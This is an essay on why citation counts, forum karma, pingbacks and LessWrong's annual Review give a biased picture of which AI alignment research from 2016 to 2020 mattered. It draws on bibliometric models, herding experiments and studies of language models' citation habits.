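# Citation counts and community attention as biased measures of AI safety impact

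## What is being counted, and what a retrospective tries to find out

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on the aims their designers and users intend. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding AI alignment research* that this young field's output rose from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Few people can read all of that, so many rely on retrospectives, which are studies or rankings that give assessments of which past contributions mattered. Donors consult them before giving money, and newcomers consult them before choosing what to read. Many retrospectives rely on attention measures, which track the notice a work has received by counting its citations, forum votes, links from later posts and places on reading lists.

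To find out in 2026 which alignment ideas from 2016 to 2020 mattered, the obvious first step is to sort the papers of those years by citations and look up the posts that people still mention. Researchers with related questions do start this way. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what alignment researchers mean by "human values". They used their own judgement and citation counts to choose four seed papers, each with more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. They then collected 576 papers that cite those four, ranked them by citations as a "weak proxy for the quality and impact of each paper", and kept 94 for close reading.

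That method suits their aim of describing the dominant school of a field, but it would work poorly for the question about 2016 to 2020. Three of the four seeds date from 2021 and 2022, so a paper from 2018, however good, could in practice enter the sample only by citing the fourth, a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (Corm, 2026) has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers built with the language model Claude. Claude first gathered about 350 papers, partly from existing lists. Corm then collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of the 350, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. Corm warns that the database leans towards the starting papers and underrepresents blog posts. A line of work that the first 350 missed, and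 that seldom cited them, is likely to be absent despite the database's size.

### What each measure records

A citation is a formal reference from one scholarly work to another, and an index such as Google Scholar counts the citations it finds to each work. Each citation shows that someone thought the earlier work worth mentioning, but the total doesn't show why. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel gathered citation counts for safety research up to 2020 (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society). They listed the most cited papers but warned that citations "at best" measure the amount of discussion about a paper, and they compared the ranking to judging importance by what people discuss on Twitter.

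Riedel and Deibel's ranking depends heavily on which papers count as safety research, because papers on the border of the field, on subjects such as self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can take many of the top places. Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, and the method Riedel and Deibel used to take counts from Google Scholar gave only totals, without the date of each citation. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, was available by 2017 but was formally published in 2020. The database's convention is to list it under 2020, so its count includes three extra years of citations.

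Karma is the vote score of a post on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. LessWrong is a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, the Alignment Forum is a curated sister site for alignment research, and the EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement. On LessWrong, a vote's weight depends on how much karma the voter has already earned, as jimrandomh and co-authors explain in their account of the site's rules. A strong vote adds one point if it comes from a new member, six if it comes from a member with 1,000 karma, and sixteen if it comes from a member with 500,000. A post's score is therefore closer to a weighted poll of the site's established members than to a head count, and it covers only those who saw the post and chose to vote.

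A pingback is a link to a forum post from a later post, and is the nearest thing a forum has to a citation. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* (2023) queried LessWrong's database because the site had no ready way to sort posts by pingbacks, partly in the hope of finding "hidden gems" for the forum's annual review. The resulting table shows that pingbacks and karma, the site's vote score, can rank posts very differently. *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, had 870 karma and 158 pingbacks. Paul Christiano's reply to it had almost the same karma, 862, but only 27 pingbacks. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* had 101 karma and 47 pingbacks, which places it last of the three by karma but second by pingbacks.

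Self-links can inflate pingback counts, just as self-citations can inflate academic citation counts. In the comments under the same post, one contributor guessed that his own entries would all vanish if the table left out self-links. Someone replied that a writer's follow-up post, if it earned a lot of karma, is still useful evidence about the post it built on. Both remarks seem right, because a much-linked series may have led its author to further work without anyone else taking it up.

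A place on a reading list records the narrower judgement of one organiser or a small committee that students should read a work. It can still bring the work hundreds of readers who did not go looking for it, and some of them will later write papers and choose what to cite.

### Why citation indexes miss much of the field

Citation counts are harder to trust in alignment research because many researchers do not publish mainly in journals and at conferences. Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum, 1,326 from blogs and personal sites, and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication. *Unintentional AI safety research* reports a 2022 survey in which "about half" of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research.

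These numbers somewhat overstate the imbalance. Riedel and Deibel point out that a typical post is a smaller piece of work than a typical paper, and Kirchner and colleagues found that their collection had missed many recent arXiv papers. More importantly, when Kirchner and colleagues grouped the articles by textual similarity, the theoretical clusters (conceptual foundations, human values, governance) were mostly on the forum, while applied work on training agents and language models was mostly on arXiv. An academic index therefore misses a larger share of the theory than of the applied work, and a ranking based on it will understate how productive the period's theorists were.

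The gap has a technical cause. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require that a site consist primarily of scholarly articles. Software then reads each article's title, author and date, ideally from tags hidden in the page, and looks for a list of formal citations under a heading such as "References". Forum writers usually cite one another with inline links, so even when Google Scholar lists a post, those links are unlikely to add to the citation count of the work it discusses.

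Google Scholar lists some EA Forum posts but not others. In *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts*, Slattery (2022) noticed posts from the forum among his search results, some under the wrong titles, and could not work out why Google had picked those ones. A few months later, *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* complained that neither site gave academics an easy way to cite a post. One commenter, the essayist Gwern, had got his personal website into Google Scholar by adding a handful of tags. More relevant to citation counts, another commenter said that a button that generates a reference is easy to build, while getting posts into the network of indexed citations is hard.

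In *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer partly blames the missing citation tool for the neglect of forum research in reports written for policymakers. Yalvacer gives no figures for this impression and adds that most AI posts are not fit for such reports anyway. But a database can also omit posts that are fit. Riedel and Deibel included a blog post only if it had already reached some threshold of notability in the community, because nobody could catalogue every post. Under that rule, their database had 125 technical web items for 2019 and 161 for 2020, compared with 92 and 82 traditionally formatted papers. The posts had therefore been selected for notability before anyone looked at their citations, while an obscure preprint faced a much lower bar for inclusion.

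The same caution applies to judgments about whole topics. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) statistically analyzed the field's literature and named value alignment the most important long-term research topic. Value alignment is one of the areas that Kirchner and colleagues found mainly on the forum. A statistical study can rank only the publications it has collected, and for a topic like this one, the choice between papers and posts determines much of the work included.

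### Four things a retrospective may be after

"Which ideas mattered?" is really several questions, and the attention measures answer one of them far better than the rest.

Attention is the easiest thing for a retrospective to measure. A historian of the field might want to know what people discussed between 2016 and 2020, and citations, karma and pingbacks are direct evidence of that, although their coverage has gaps.

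Use by later researchers is a stricter standard than citation, because it requires that somebody adopted a work's method, tested its claim, or framed a new problem in its terms. Citation totals mix such cases with passing mentions in introductions, and only reading the citing papers can separate them. Smart and colleagues had to do this kind of reading to exclude papers that used the phrase "value alignment" only in a cursory way. Citation counts can also miss uses entirely, as when an engineer adopts a technique from a post and never writes about it.

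Scientific merit depends on whether the argument is sound, the experiment supports the conclusion, and the method does what its inventors claim. It doesn't depend on readership, so even a post that nobody read can have merit. A famous paper can turn out to be wrong, and may gather citations because so many people find it worth correcting.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contribution, or *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, where *Y*₁ is the outcome with the contribution and *Y*₀ the outcome without it. Nobody ever observes *Y*₀. Suppose two groups are close to the same result. One publishes in March, and the other then drops a project it would have published in September. The March paper collects all the citations and deserves its reputation for merit, but its counterfactual impact may be no more than a six-month head start. A little-read memo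 that led one laboratory not to run a dangerous experiment has no citations, yet its impact could be much greater.

A reader on the EA Forum asked about papers missing from the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, including work by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. One of the database's makers added the papers for the time being but considered them borderline, because they would probably have been written even if nobody did research out of concern for transformative AI ("maybe that's wrong?"). The maker said that quality was not the reason. This counterfactual judgement affects how much credit a donor to safety research should claim for the papers, but leaves open how much good they did once they existed. A retrospective for donors needs to address both questions, and a citation count doesn't answer either of them.

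### Survivorship bias and two errors that resemble it

During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald, of Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, studied the damage on aircraft that had returned from combat. In the usual telling, officers proposed to add armour where these planes had the most holes. Wald saw that the sample included only planes that had survived their damage. Few of them had damaged engines because most planes hit there had not returned, so the armour belonged where the returning planes had the fewest holes.

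Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that lasted and treating them as if they were all the cases. For example, a retrospective might cover research agendas, which are lines of work with shared aims or methods, usually spanning several papers and people. Suppose it shows that most of the best-known agendas of 2016 to 2020 had the backing of a large organisation. This wouldn't establish that such backing produces good research, because the forgotten agendas may have had large backers just as often. Checking that requires data on the whole cohort, meaning all the ideas begun in the period, whether or not they lasted.

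Publication bias arises earlier than survivorship bias, when researchers don't write up work that failed or gave a dull result. Survivorship bias can arise even in a field where everyone publishes everything, if some of the work is later overlooked. For example, a post from 2017 may still be online but missing from every list that a later reader is likely to open.

Even a complete list of papers would not remove hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome, once known, as more predictable than it was. A judge in 2026 may see a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences as an obvious landmark because the judge knows, as readers in 2017 did not, that AI companies went on to train language models with human feedback.

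### The two positions

How much survivorship bias distorts a retrospective depends on why some ideas survived. On one view, attention mostly follows merit, because researchers read each other's work critically, try the methods, and drop what fails. Individual citations and votes may be careless, but the errors largely cancel out across hundreds of readers. If so, the ideas that people still cite are a fair guide to the best ideas of their time, and a retrospective loses little by missing the others.

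On the other view, attention depends enough on earlier attention, fashion and institutional backing to be misleading. Work that already has attention attracts more because of it, an effect called cumulative advantage. *Improving on the Karma System* raises the suspicion, without measuring it, that this happens on a small scale when highly upvoted posts attract further votes simply because they have so many, apart from any help from the site's ranking. If the effect is widespread, two ideas of equal merit could receive very different amounts of attention for reasons unrelated to either idea.

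Hardly anyone holds either view in a pure form, and the disagreement is about proportions. Evidence that separates merit from attention would help to settle it, such as studies that show different readers the same work with different scores attached, or that ask people to judge forgotten work without telling them it was forgotten. Even if the first view proved clearly right, attention would still not measure one of the four targets. If good ideas reliably get read, they may also reliably be discovered by someone else, so the most deservedly famous paper of 2018 could be one that the field would have had by 2019 anyway.

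## How cited papers attract more citations

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the sociologist Robert Merton, is the best-known account of cumulative advantage in science. Merton drew heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's early-1960s interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly told her that eminent scientists get too much credit, and that unknown ones get too little for work that is sometimes just as good. Merton named this pattern the Matthew effect after the verse "unto everyone that hath shall be given" in the Gospel of Matthew.

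To show that fame draws credit independently of merit, researchers need contributions of equal quality, which are hard to find. Merton looked to joint papers and to discoveries that several people had made independently. His *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) retells the case of the biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby, who wrote a pair of papers together and published them back to back in the same journal. Hubby was the senior author of the paper describing a method, and Lewontin of the paper applying it. Lewontin's paper received about 525 citations and Hubby's about 310. Lewontin was much better known to the population geneticists who read the papers, and the two men attributed the gap to the Matthew effect. They may be right, although some readers may have had more use for the results than for the method.

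If readers think better of a paper because of its author's reputation, its citations overstate its merit. But a reputation also attracts money, students and equipment, which may help the scientist write better papers that deserve their extra citations. Any test of the Matthew effect has to distinguish between these two possibilities.

### A model in which citations breed citations

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price modeled cumulative advantage mathematically in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In his model, each new paper cites some of the older ones, and the chance that a citation goes to a particular older paper is proportional to the citations that paper already has, plus a constant. This produces cumulative advantage even if no author is famous. Without the constant, a new paper could never get its first citation. Price set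 it at one, which amounts to counting a paper's publication as a citation.

Many people find papers by reading the reference lists of other papers, and a paper with 50 citations appears in 50 lists. Popular papers could therefore attract more citations even if researchers don't admire them. *Scale-free identity* (2024) reports that most studies of citation networks have found a linear relationship between a paper's existing citations and the rate at which it gains new ones, so a paper with twice as many citations gains new ones about twice as fast.

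Price then worked out how many papers should end up with each number of citations. Let *n* be a paper's citations plus one, let *f*(*n*) be the share of papers at that level, and let *a* be the average number of citations per paper. Papers reach level *n* by gaining a citation at level *n* − 1, and they leave it by gaining another. When the shares have settled down,

*f*(*n*) = *f*(*n* − 1) × (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1 + 1/*a*).

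For large *n*, this makes *f*(*n*) shrink in proportion to 1/*n* raised to the power 2 + 1/*a*. In this relationship, called a power law, each doubling of the citation count divides the number of papers by the same factor, however high the count already is. With an average of one citation per paper, the power is 3 and the factor is 8, so for every eight papers with about 100 citations there is one with about 200.

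Power laws allow for citation counts so high that they would be almost impossible if citations fell at random. Suppose again that papers have one citation each on average. If every paper had the same chance of each new citation, only about one paper in a hundred million would get more than ten, compared with about one in 78 in Price's model.

Price compared the model with counts from the Science Citation Index, an early database of citations. For a single year's citations, he expected a power of about 3 and measured 3.2. For a single quarter, when papers have fewer citations on average, he expected about 6 and measured 5.3. Of every 10,000 papers cited in the 1967 index, about 7,280 had one citation and only 28 had more than 20. The agreement is good for such a simple model, but a model can reproduce the overall pattern without correctly explaining why any one paper succeeded.

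### Two equally good papers

A smaller example shows how far luck alone can separate papers. Two papers of equal merit appear on the same day. Every later author cites exactly one of them, choosing each with probability proportional to one plus its citation count. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn.

Either paper is equally likely to get the first citation. The one that gets it then has a weight of two against the other's one, so it has a two-thirds chance of getting the second citation. After two citations, it is equally likely that the first paper has both, that the second has both, or that each has one.

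All possible splits remain equally likely at every later stage. Any particular order in which one paper gets *k* of 100 citations has probability *k*! (100 − *k*)! / 101!, and there are 100! / (*k*! (100 − *k*)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/101 for every *k*, so a split of 100 to 0 is as likely as 50 to 50. One of the two papers has at least 90 citations in 22 of the 101 possible splits, so the chance of this is about 22%. If each author had instead flipped a fair coin to choose which paper to cite, the chance would be about three in a hundred quadrillion.

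The lead also tends to last. The paper that wins the opening coin flip is ahead after 100 citations about 75% of the time. Even a result of 92 to 8 doesn't reflect a difference in quality in this example, though someone who saw only the final counts might attribute it to some strength of the winning paper, and could probably find one.

### Adding fitness and age

Papers differ in merit, and most eventually go out of date. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) added both facts to Price's account. In its model, a paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the product of three quantities: the citations it already has, an ageing curve that eventually falls as its novelty wears off, and a number called its fitness, which is higher for papers that the community finds more novel or important.

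Solving the model gives the number of citations *c* that a paper has collected by time *t* after publication:

*c*(*t*) = *m* (exp[*λ* Φ((ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*)] − 1).

Here *λ* is the paper's fitness relative to other papers, *μ* sets how soon its citations peak, and *σ* sets how slowly they fade. *m* is the average length of a reference list, which Wang and colleagues set at 30, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. As time passes Φ approaches 1, and the paper's lifetime total approaches

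*c*(∞) = *m* (exp[*λ*] − 1).

The total number of citations depends on fitness alone and rises steeply with it. A fitness of 1 gives about 52 citations, 2 gives 192, and 3 gives 573. Existing citations multiply the effect of fitness, so papers differ much more in citations than in fitness.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on a collection of 463,348 papers from the Physical Review journals. When they removed the effect of existing citations, the model still worked for papers with lifetime totals below about eight or nine citations, but failed for those with moderate or large totals. This supports Price, because the model needs cumulative advantage to reproduce the citation histories of the papers that a retrospective is likely to notice.

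The evidence for the model's forecasts is weaker than its reported success rate suggests. Wang and colleagues fitted the model to the first five years of citations to Physical Review papers from the 1960s, then forecast the next 25 years. They report that 93.5% of the papers stayed within the predicted range, meaning within about two standard deviations of the forecast. Each paper had its own range, which was wider when the forecast was less certain. The high success rate therefore shows that the ranges reflected the uncertainty, but not how narrow they were. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the model can't predict a revival caused by outside developments. Citations to Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's mathematical work surged four decades after publication, when network science emerged. The model would also fail to predict a late rise in citations to an alignment idea from 2018 that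 became useful only with later AI systems.

Fitness is also easy to mistake for merit. Wang and colleagues say they set aside a paper's intrinsic value and treat fitness as a measure of "the community's response". They estimate fitness from citations, so a paper could have high fitness because its argument is right, its author is famous, or its topic is fashionable.

### Does a famous author cause more citations?

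The ideal way to separate reputation from quality would be to make an author suddenly famous without changing their papers. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, came close to this by studying life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research funder, had appointed as investigators. The appointment is a major honour and brings a large research budget, which could improve a scientist's later papers but not those already in print. Azoulay and colleagues therefore looked only at papers published before the appointment.

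They followed 424 scientists appointed between 1984 and 2003. The comparison group was 2,375 scientists who had won respected early-career prizes in the same fields. For each appointee's paper, they looked for a comparison group paper from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and an almost identical citation record up to the appointment. They found a match for about half of the papers, which gave 3,636 pairs. They excluded self-citations.

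Across all the pairs, the appointment made little difference to citations. Papers at least two years old at the time gained little or nothing. The clear exception was papers from the year just before the appointment, which received 24 extra citations on average over the next ten years, while the matching papers received 68 in total. That would move a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. The Scientist, covering the version published in *Management Science* in 2014, reported a smaller gain for papers published just before the appointment, 12% more citations than expected. The 2012 working paper had not been peer reviewed, so the later figure probably deserves more weight.

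Even the extra citations to recent papers may not all come from reputation. A paper only a few months old has almost no citation record to match on, and the selection panel may have recognised a quality in it that was not yet reflected in its citations. Azoulay and colleagues also checked whether the panel's own circle explained the rise by separately counting citations from members of the National Academy of Sciences and from existing investigators, and found that it did not.

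On the other hand, the study may understate cumulative advantage as a whole. Everyone in the comparison group had already won a prize, so the study measured what happens when a successful scientist becomes more eminent. The difference between an unknown author and a famous one could be larger. More importantly, the papers in each pair started with the same number of citations. This was necessary to isolate the effect of the author's reputation, but it held constant the paper's own citation count, which drives Price's model. Earlier citations could therefore have a large effect even if the author's name has a small one.

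The effect was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on new subjects, papers that drew on other fields, and younger scientists. Azoulay told MIT News that reputation mattered more when people had more reason to be unsure of the science or the scientist. Much alignment research from 2016 to 2020 was new, borrowed from several disciplines and often appeared outside prestigious journals. If its readers behaved like life scientists, an author's reputation may have increased citations more than the overall average suggests.

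Azoulay and colleagues also describe a natural experiment by Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) in which some authors' names were hidden by chance. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, sometimes shortened the list of authors on a proposal to "et al." People were less likely to download the proposal when this hid an eminent author than when it hid an obscure one. This result concerns downloads rather than citations, but readers seldom cite a proposal without first opening it. Experiments that directly manipulate votes and download counts are also relevant, and belong with the discussion of forums.

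### Why large fields settle on old favourites

Cumulative advantage would matter less if the most-cited papers changed often. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that the most-cited papers change much less often in subjects with many publications.

In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. As the field grew, the share going to the less cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to little more than 20%. The ranking of the most cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans measured the correlation between each subject's ranking of its 50 most cited papers and the ranking a year later, where 1 would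 mean an identical order. The correlation rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. In fields that publish 100,000 papers a year, yearly citations to the most cited papers don't fall on average, while those to papers just outside the top 1% fall by about 17% a year.

Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers rely on familiar papers to make sense of new ones, and that authors respond by tying their work to those familiar papers. They also suggest that when too many ideas arrive at once, each can prevent the others from spreading. In small fields, papers that reached the most cited 0.1% took a median of nine years to get there. In the largest fields they took less than a year, which is too fast for readers to have found them gradually through reference lists. Cumulative advantage may therefore help papers stay at the top of a large field more than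 it helps them get there.

The study is observational, and Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes. Their *Supplementary Information* discusses the main alternative, that a young field tries many directions, settles on a fruitful set of papers and then grows because of them. In that case the concentration of citations would partly reflect a good choice of papers. Field size still had a significant effect when Chu and Evans allowed for the passage of time, so the maturing of a field doesn't fully explain the concentration.

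It is hard to say whether alignment research should be treated as a small field or as part of a large one. On its own, it produced a few hundred articles a year when Kirchner and colleagues counted them, and the leading papers in a field that small should change often. But applied alignment papers also compete for the attention of AI researchers in general, and artificial intelligence is among the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. A theoretical forum post and a paper on training language models may therefore have quite different odds of being displaced by newer work, even if they came out in the same month.

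### Language models as a new source of citations

Researchers now often ask language models to suggest references and help write literature reviews. Published text mentions famous papers far more often than obscure ones, so models trained on it might recommend the famous ones too readily.

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large language models reflect human citation patterns with a heightened citation bias* that models tend to cite papers that are already highly cited. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises their large-scale experiments, in which models generating reference lists strongly favoured these papers, and also recent work, short titles and prestigious venues.

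*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured LLMs' preference for highly cited papers by checking references from ten models. Among the real references, the median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, while typical papers in the four fields it covered had between 50 and 100. This gap exaggerates how far the models differ from human authors, who also cite well-known papers more than typical ones. Counting only real references may widen the gap further, because if models invent details more often when recalling obscure papers, more of those references are excluded.

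Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared models with human authors more fairly. They hid more than 63,000 passages containing citations in 1,746 papers from leading conferences on language processing, and had six models write replacements, so that each model's choices could be compared with what the human author had cited at the same point. The models still cited popular papers too often. They also leaned towards older papers, whereas *Who Gets Cited?* reports that Algaba and colleagues found a preference for recent work. The bias towards popular papers is therefore better established than any bias about age.

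Liu and colleagues found the bias strongest where an author cites a paper to contrast it with another, a purpose for which people often choose recent and little-known work. The models were also less critical than people of the papers they cited. Both tendencies would make it harder for a paper's readers to find a neglected objection to it. However, the models cited authors at a greater social distance from the writer, measured by chains of co-authorship, than people often do. A model may therefore help an outsider whose paper is already popular, but it will do less for an obscure paper that only the author's friends would have known to cite.

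If researchers accept these suggestions, the extra citations enter the record that later readers and models learn from. None of these experiments measured how often researchers accept the suggestions, so the size of this feedback is unknown. The feedback could affect a project such as Corm's database, for which Claude gathered the starting papers.

### When one paper really is better

The two-paper example assumes equal merit, and in Price's model a paper's only advantage is its existing citations. But people may also cite a paper more because it is better. We can't tell from the overall distribution of citations how much each cause contributes. *Learning the mechanisms of network growth* (2024) shows that if fitness follows a power law, citations will too, even if earlier citations have no influence. It also reports work by Zhou, Holme and co-authors in which a model driven by fitness described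 citation networks better than one driven by existing citations. This is hard to reconcile with the Physical Review results, where Wang and colleagues needed both fitness and existing citations.

Cumulative advantage magnifies differences in merit as well as luck. Suppose one of the two papers is better, and its weight (citations plus one) is multiplied by 1.2. After 100 citations, the weaker paper is ahead about 31% of the time. If the better paper's weight is doubled instead, the weaker paper is ahead only about 3% of the time. So when two papers start with equal citations, a clearly better paper usually ends up ahead, and the weaker paper gets ahead mostly when the two are similar in merit.

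A head start can keep a weaker paper ahead of a better one. Suppose the weaker paper has ten citations before the other appears, perhaps because its author is well known or a popular course assigned it. Even if the better paper would attract citations at twice the rate when their counts were equal, the weaker one will still have the higher total about four times in five after they receive another 100 citations between them. The better paper should eventually overtake it if people keep citing both, but in a young field whose interests change every few years, they may stop before that happens.

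## How forum votes and yearly reviews decide which posts are remembered

An early lead in votes can affect a forum post's readership within hours. LessWrong's front page has traditionally ranked posts by karma divided by a power of their age, so a post must keep earning votes to hold its place. Suppose the divisor is the age in hours plus two, raised to the power 1.15. A two-day-old post with 100 karma then ranks about the same as a two-hour-old post with five or six. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, so this ranking applies to them too.

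Under such a formula, the first few votes matter a great deal, and very few people cast them. Most long-term members have a strong vote worth eight or nine points, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. One such vote would move the two-hour-old post in the earlier example ahead of the more popular post. If no long-term member is reading at the time, the post may slide down the page before the people who would have liked it see it. The score also hides disagreement. If all votes have equal weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes gets the same karma as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

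Once a post has left the front page, readers find it mainly because moderators curated it or later posts linked to it. Moderators curate a few posts, which keeps them prominent for longer and sends them to subscribers by email. A post that is neither curated nor linked stays online, but readers have to search for it.

Karma also favours some kinds of writing over others. *Karma Police*, an essay on the EA Forum's ranking system, argues that because most voters aren't experts, they upvote posts that a typical member can understand and check. Posts about the community or its spending therefore do well, while specific, hard-to-verify criticisms do badly. Defenders of karma reply that high scores help general readers find posts that are probably worth their time. They may well be right, but people writing a retrospective also have to interpret low scores, and a technical post may score low only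 because few people could follow it.

### What a random early vote can do

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment to test whether early popularity causes later popularity on a social news site whose users vote on each other's comments. Of 101,281 new comments, they randomly gave 4,049 an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left the rest alone. The first person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it too, and its final score was 25% higher on average. The fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. Upvotes produced herding in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but had no clear effect in economics or information technology.

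For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group couldn't see other people's choices, so its downloads served as a measure of each song's appeal. The researchers split everyone else among eight separate "worlds", where they saw only that world's download counts. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

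Songs that did well in one world often did much worse in another. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 for appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. Popular songs took a larger share of downloads when people could see the counts. Success was even more unequal in a second version, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid.

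Neither experiment transfers directly to a forum of specialists. A listener can reject a song in seconds, while people who vote on alignment posts often know the subject and may read a long argument before judging it. Muchnik and colleagues also found no clear herding in some topics, which suggests that the effect depends on the audience. But LessWrong orders its posts partly by score, as the second music experiment did, and an early vote there can carry several times the weight of the single vote that Muchnik and colleagues added. Speculative arguments about future AI systems are also hard to judge on first reading, which leaves more room for other people's opinions to influence voters.

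The closest test on LessWrong was informal and varied a post's first comment instead of its first vote. It found a medium to large effect on karma, but the data didn't fit the statistical assumptions, so the effect may not be real. Without a better experiment, it is reasonable to guess that the music result also holds for forums. Excellent posts would usually get noticed and terrible ones usually wouldn't, but luck would strongly affect the order of the rest.

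### Links as a second opinion

The posts of 2022 rank quite differently by pingbacks than by karma. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* is near the top by links despite its modest karma, while *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* had 647 karma but only 17 links.

Pingbacks correct some of karma's faults. A vote takes one click, and people usually vote while a post is on the front page. A writer who links to a post a year later has remembered it and found a use for it. Each link also counts equally, however much karma the writer has. A specialised post can therefore do well if it interests a few dozen people who write. *Externalized reasoning oversight*, a 2022 proposal to supervise language models by checking the reasoning they produce as text, had a modest 117 karma but 29 links, all from other writers.

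The spreadsheet behind the pingback ranking also separates out authors' links to their own work. Its counts are sometimes one higher than those in the published table. Only two of the links to *AGI Ruin* come from its own author, compared with 13 of the 48 links to *How likely is deceptive alignment?* The spreadsheet's 99 posts include 12 instalments of Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AI. These have 247 links in total, but only 56 came from other people. *Notes on Resolve* has 28 links, all from its own author.

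Pingbacks still depend on karma after self-links are removed. Writers can link only to posts they have seen, and karma affects what they see. Each link then brings new readers who may link in turn, much as citations lead to more citations in Price's model. The spreadsheet also adds up the karma of the linking posts, which helps filter out trivial links but brings voters' tastes back into the measure. Links can also be objections, and many of those to *AGI Ruin* come from people who were arguing with it.

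Pingbacks can also lag behind a post's importance. A 2022 interim report on sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, had 126 karma and 17 pingbacks, too few for the year's top fifty. The method became central to interpretability research over the following two years.

### Where a post drops out of the annual Review

LessWrong tries to correct first impressions with an annual Review, in which members vote on posts that are one to two years old. Posts from 2024, for example, went through the Review in the winter of 2025–26. In its guide to the process, LessWrong compares the Review to peer review and explains that the delay gives hype time to fade and flaws time to surface.

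The Review begins with two weeks of nominations, in which a post needs two positive votes to advance. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* asked members to spend about 30 minutes browsing the nomination page. *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), the site team's launch post for the following year's Review, encouraged members to give at least a rough vote based on what they remembered. These are sensible requests for volunteers, but they favour posts that people already remember.

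During the next four weeks, members write reviews. A post needs at least one review to advance, and reviewed posts move to the top of the voting list. The final vote lasts two weeks. Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses ten, and strength 9 uses 45. A voter can therefore give the strongest rating to at most 11 posts before the site scales their votes down. The fifty highest-scoring posts go into "Best of LessWrong".

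The figures below come from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), the 2023 results already mentioned, and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026). The nomination count for 2022 comes from RobertM's *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023).

| Year of posts | Posts written | Nominated | Reviewed, with a positive final score | Best of LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,330 | 339 | 161 | 50 |
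| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 50 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 50 |

Of the 4,776 posts from 2024 that missed the top fifty, 4,155 (87%) had no nomination. Only 146 got a review and a positive score but too few votes. So the Review's voters never weighed most of the forgotten posts against the famous ones. Most of those 4,155 posts were probably unremarkable, and nobody could expect volunteers to reread them all in two weeks, but the Review would also have missed any good post that people had overlooked.

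Another 475 posts from 2024 were nominated but didn't reach a positive final score. The published totals don't show how many lacked a second vote or a review and how many reached the final vote but failed there. In the 2022 Review, only seven of the 168 posts in the final vote failed to get a positive score, so the earlier requirements probably removed nearly all of the 475. Authors can meet the review requirement by reviewing their own posts, and at least one openly did so because nobody else had. A researcher who has left the field is less likely to do this.

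Karma also influences which posts get nominated. Any post is eligible, but *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars for 86 Cents* describes posts with at least 100 karma as the default candidates. When a post reaches 100, a bot opens a prediction market on whether it will make the top fifty, with a starting probability of 14%. An early push that raised a post's karma by 25%, as in the comment experiment, would take it from 80 to 100 and give it this extra exposure. In the Review of 2022 posts, RobertM's list of early front-runners began with *AGI Ruin*, and the first seven posts on the list all had roughly 300 karma or more.

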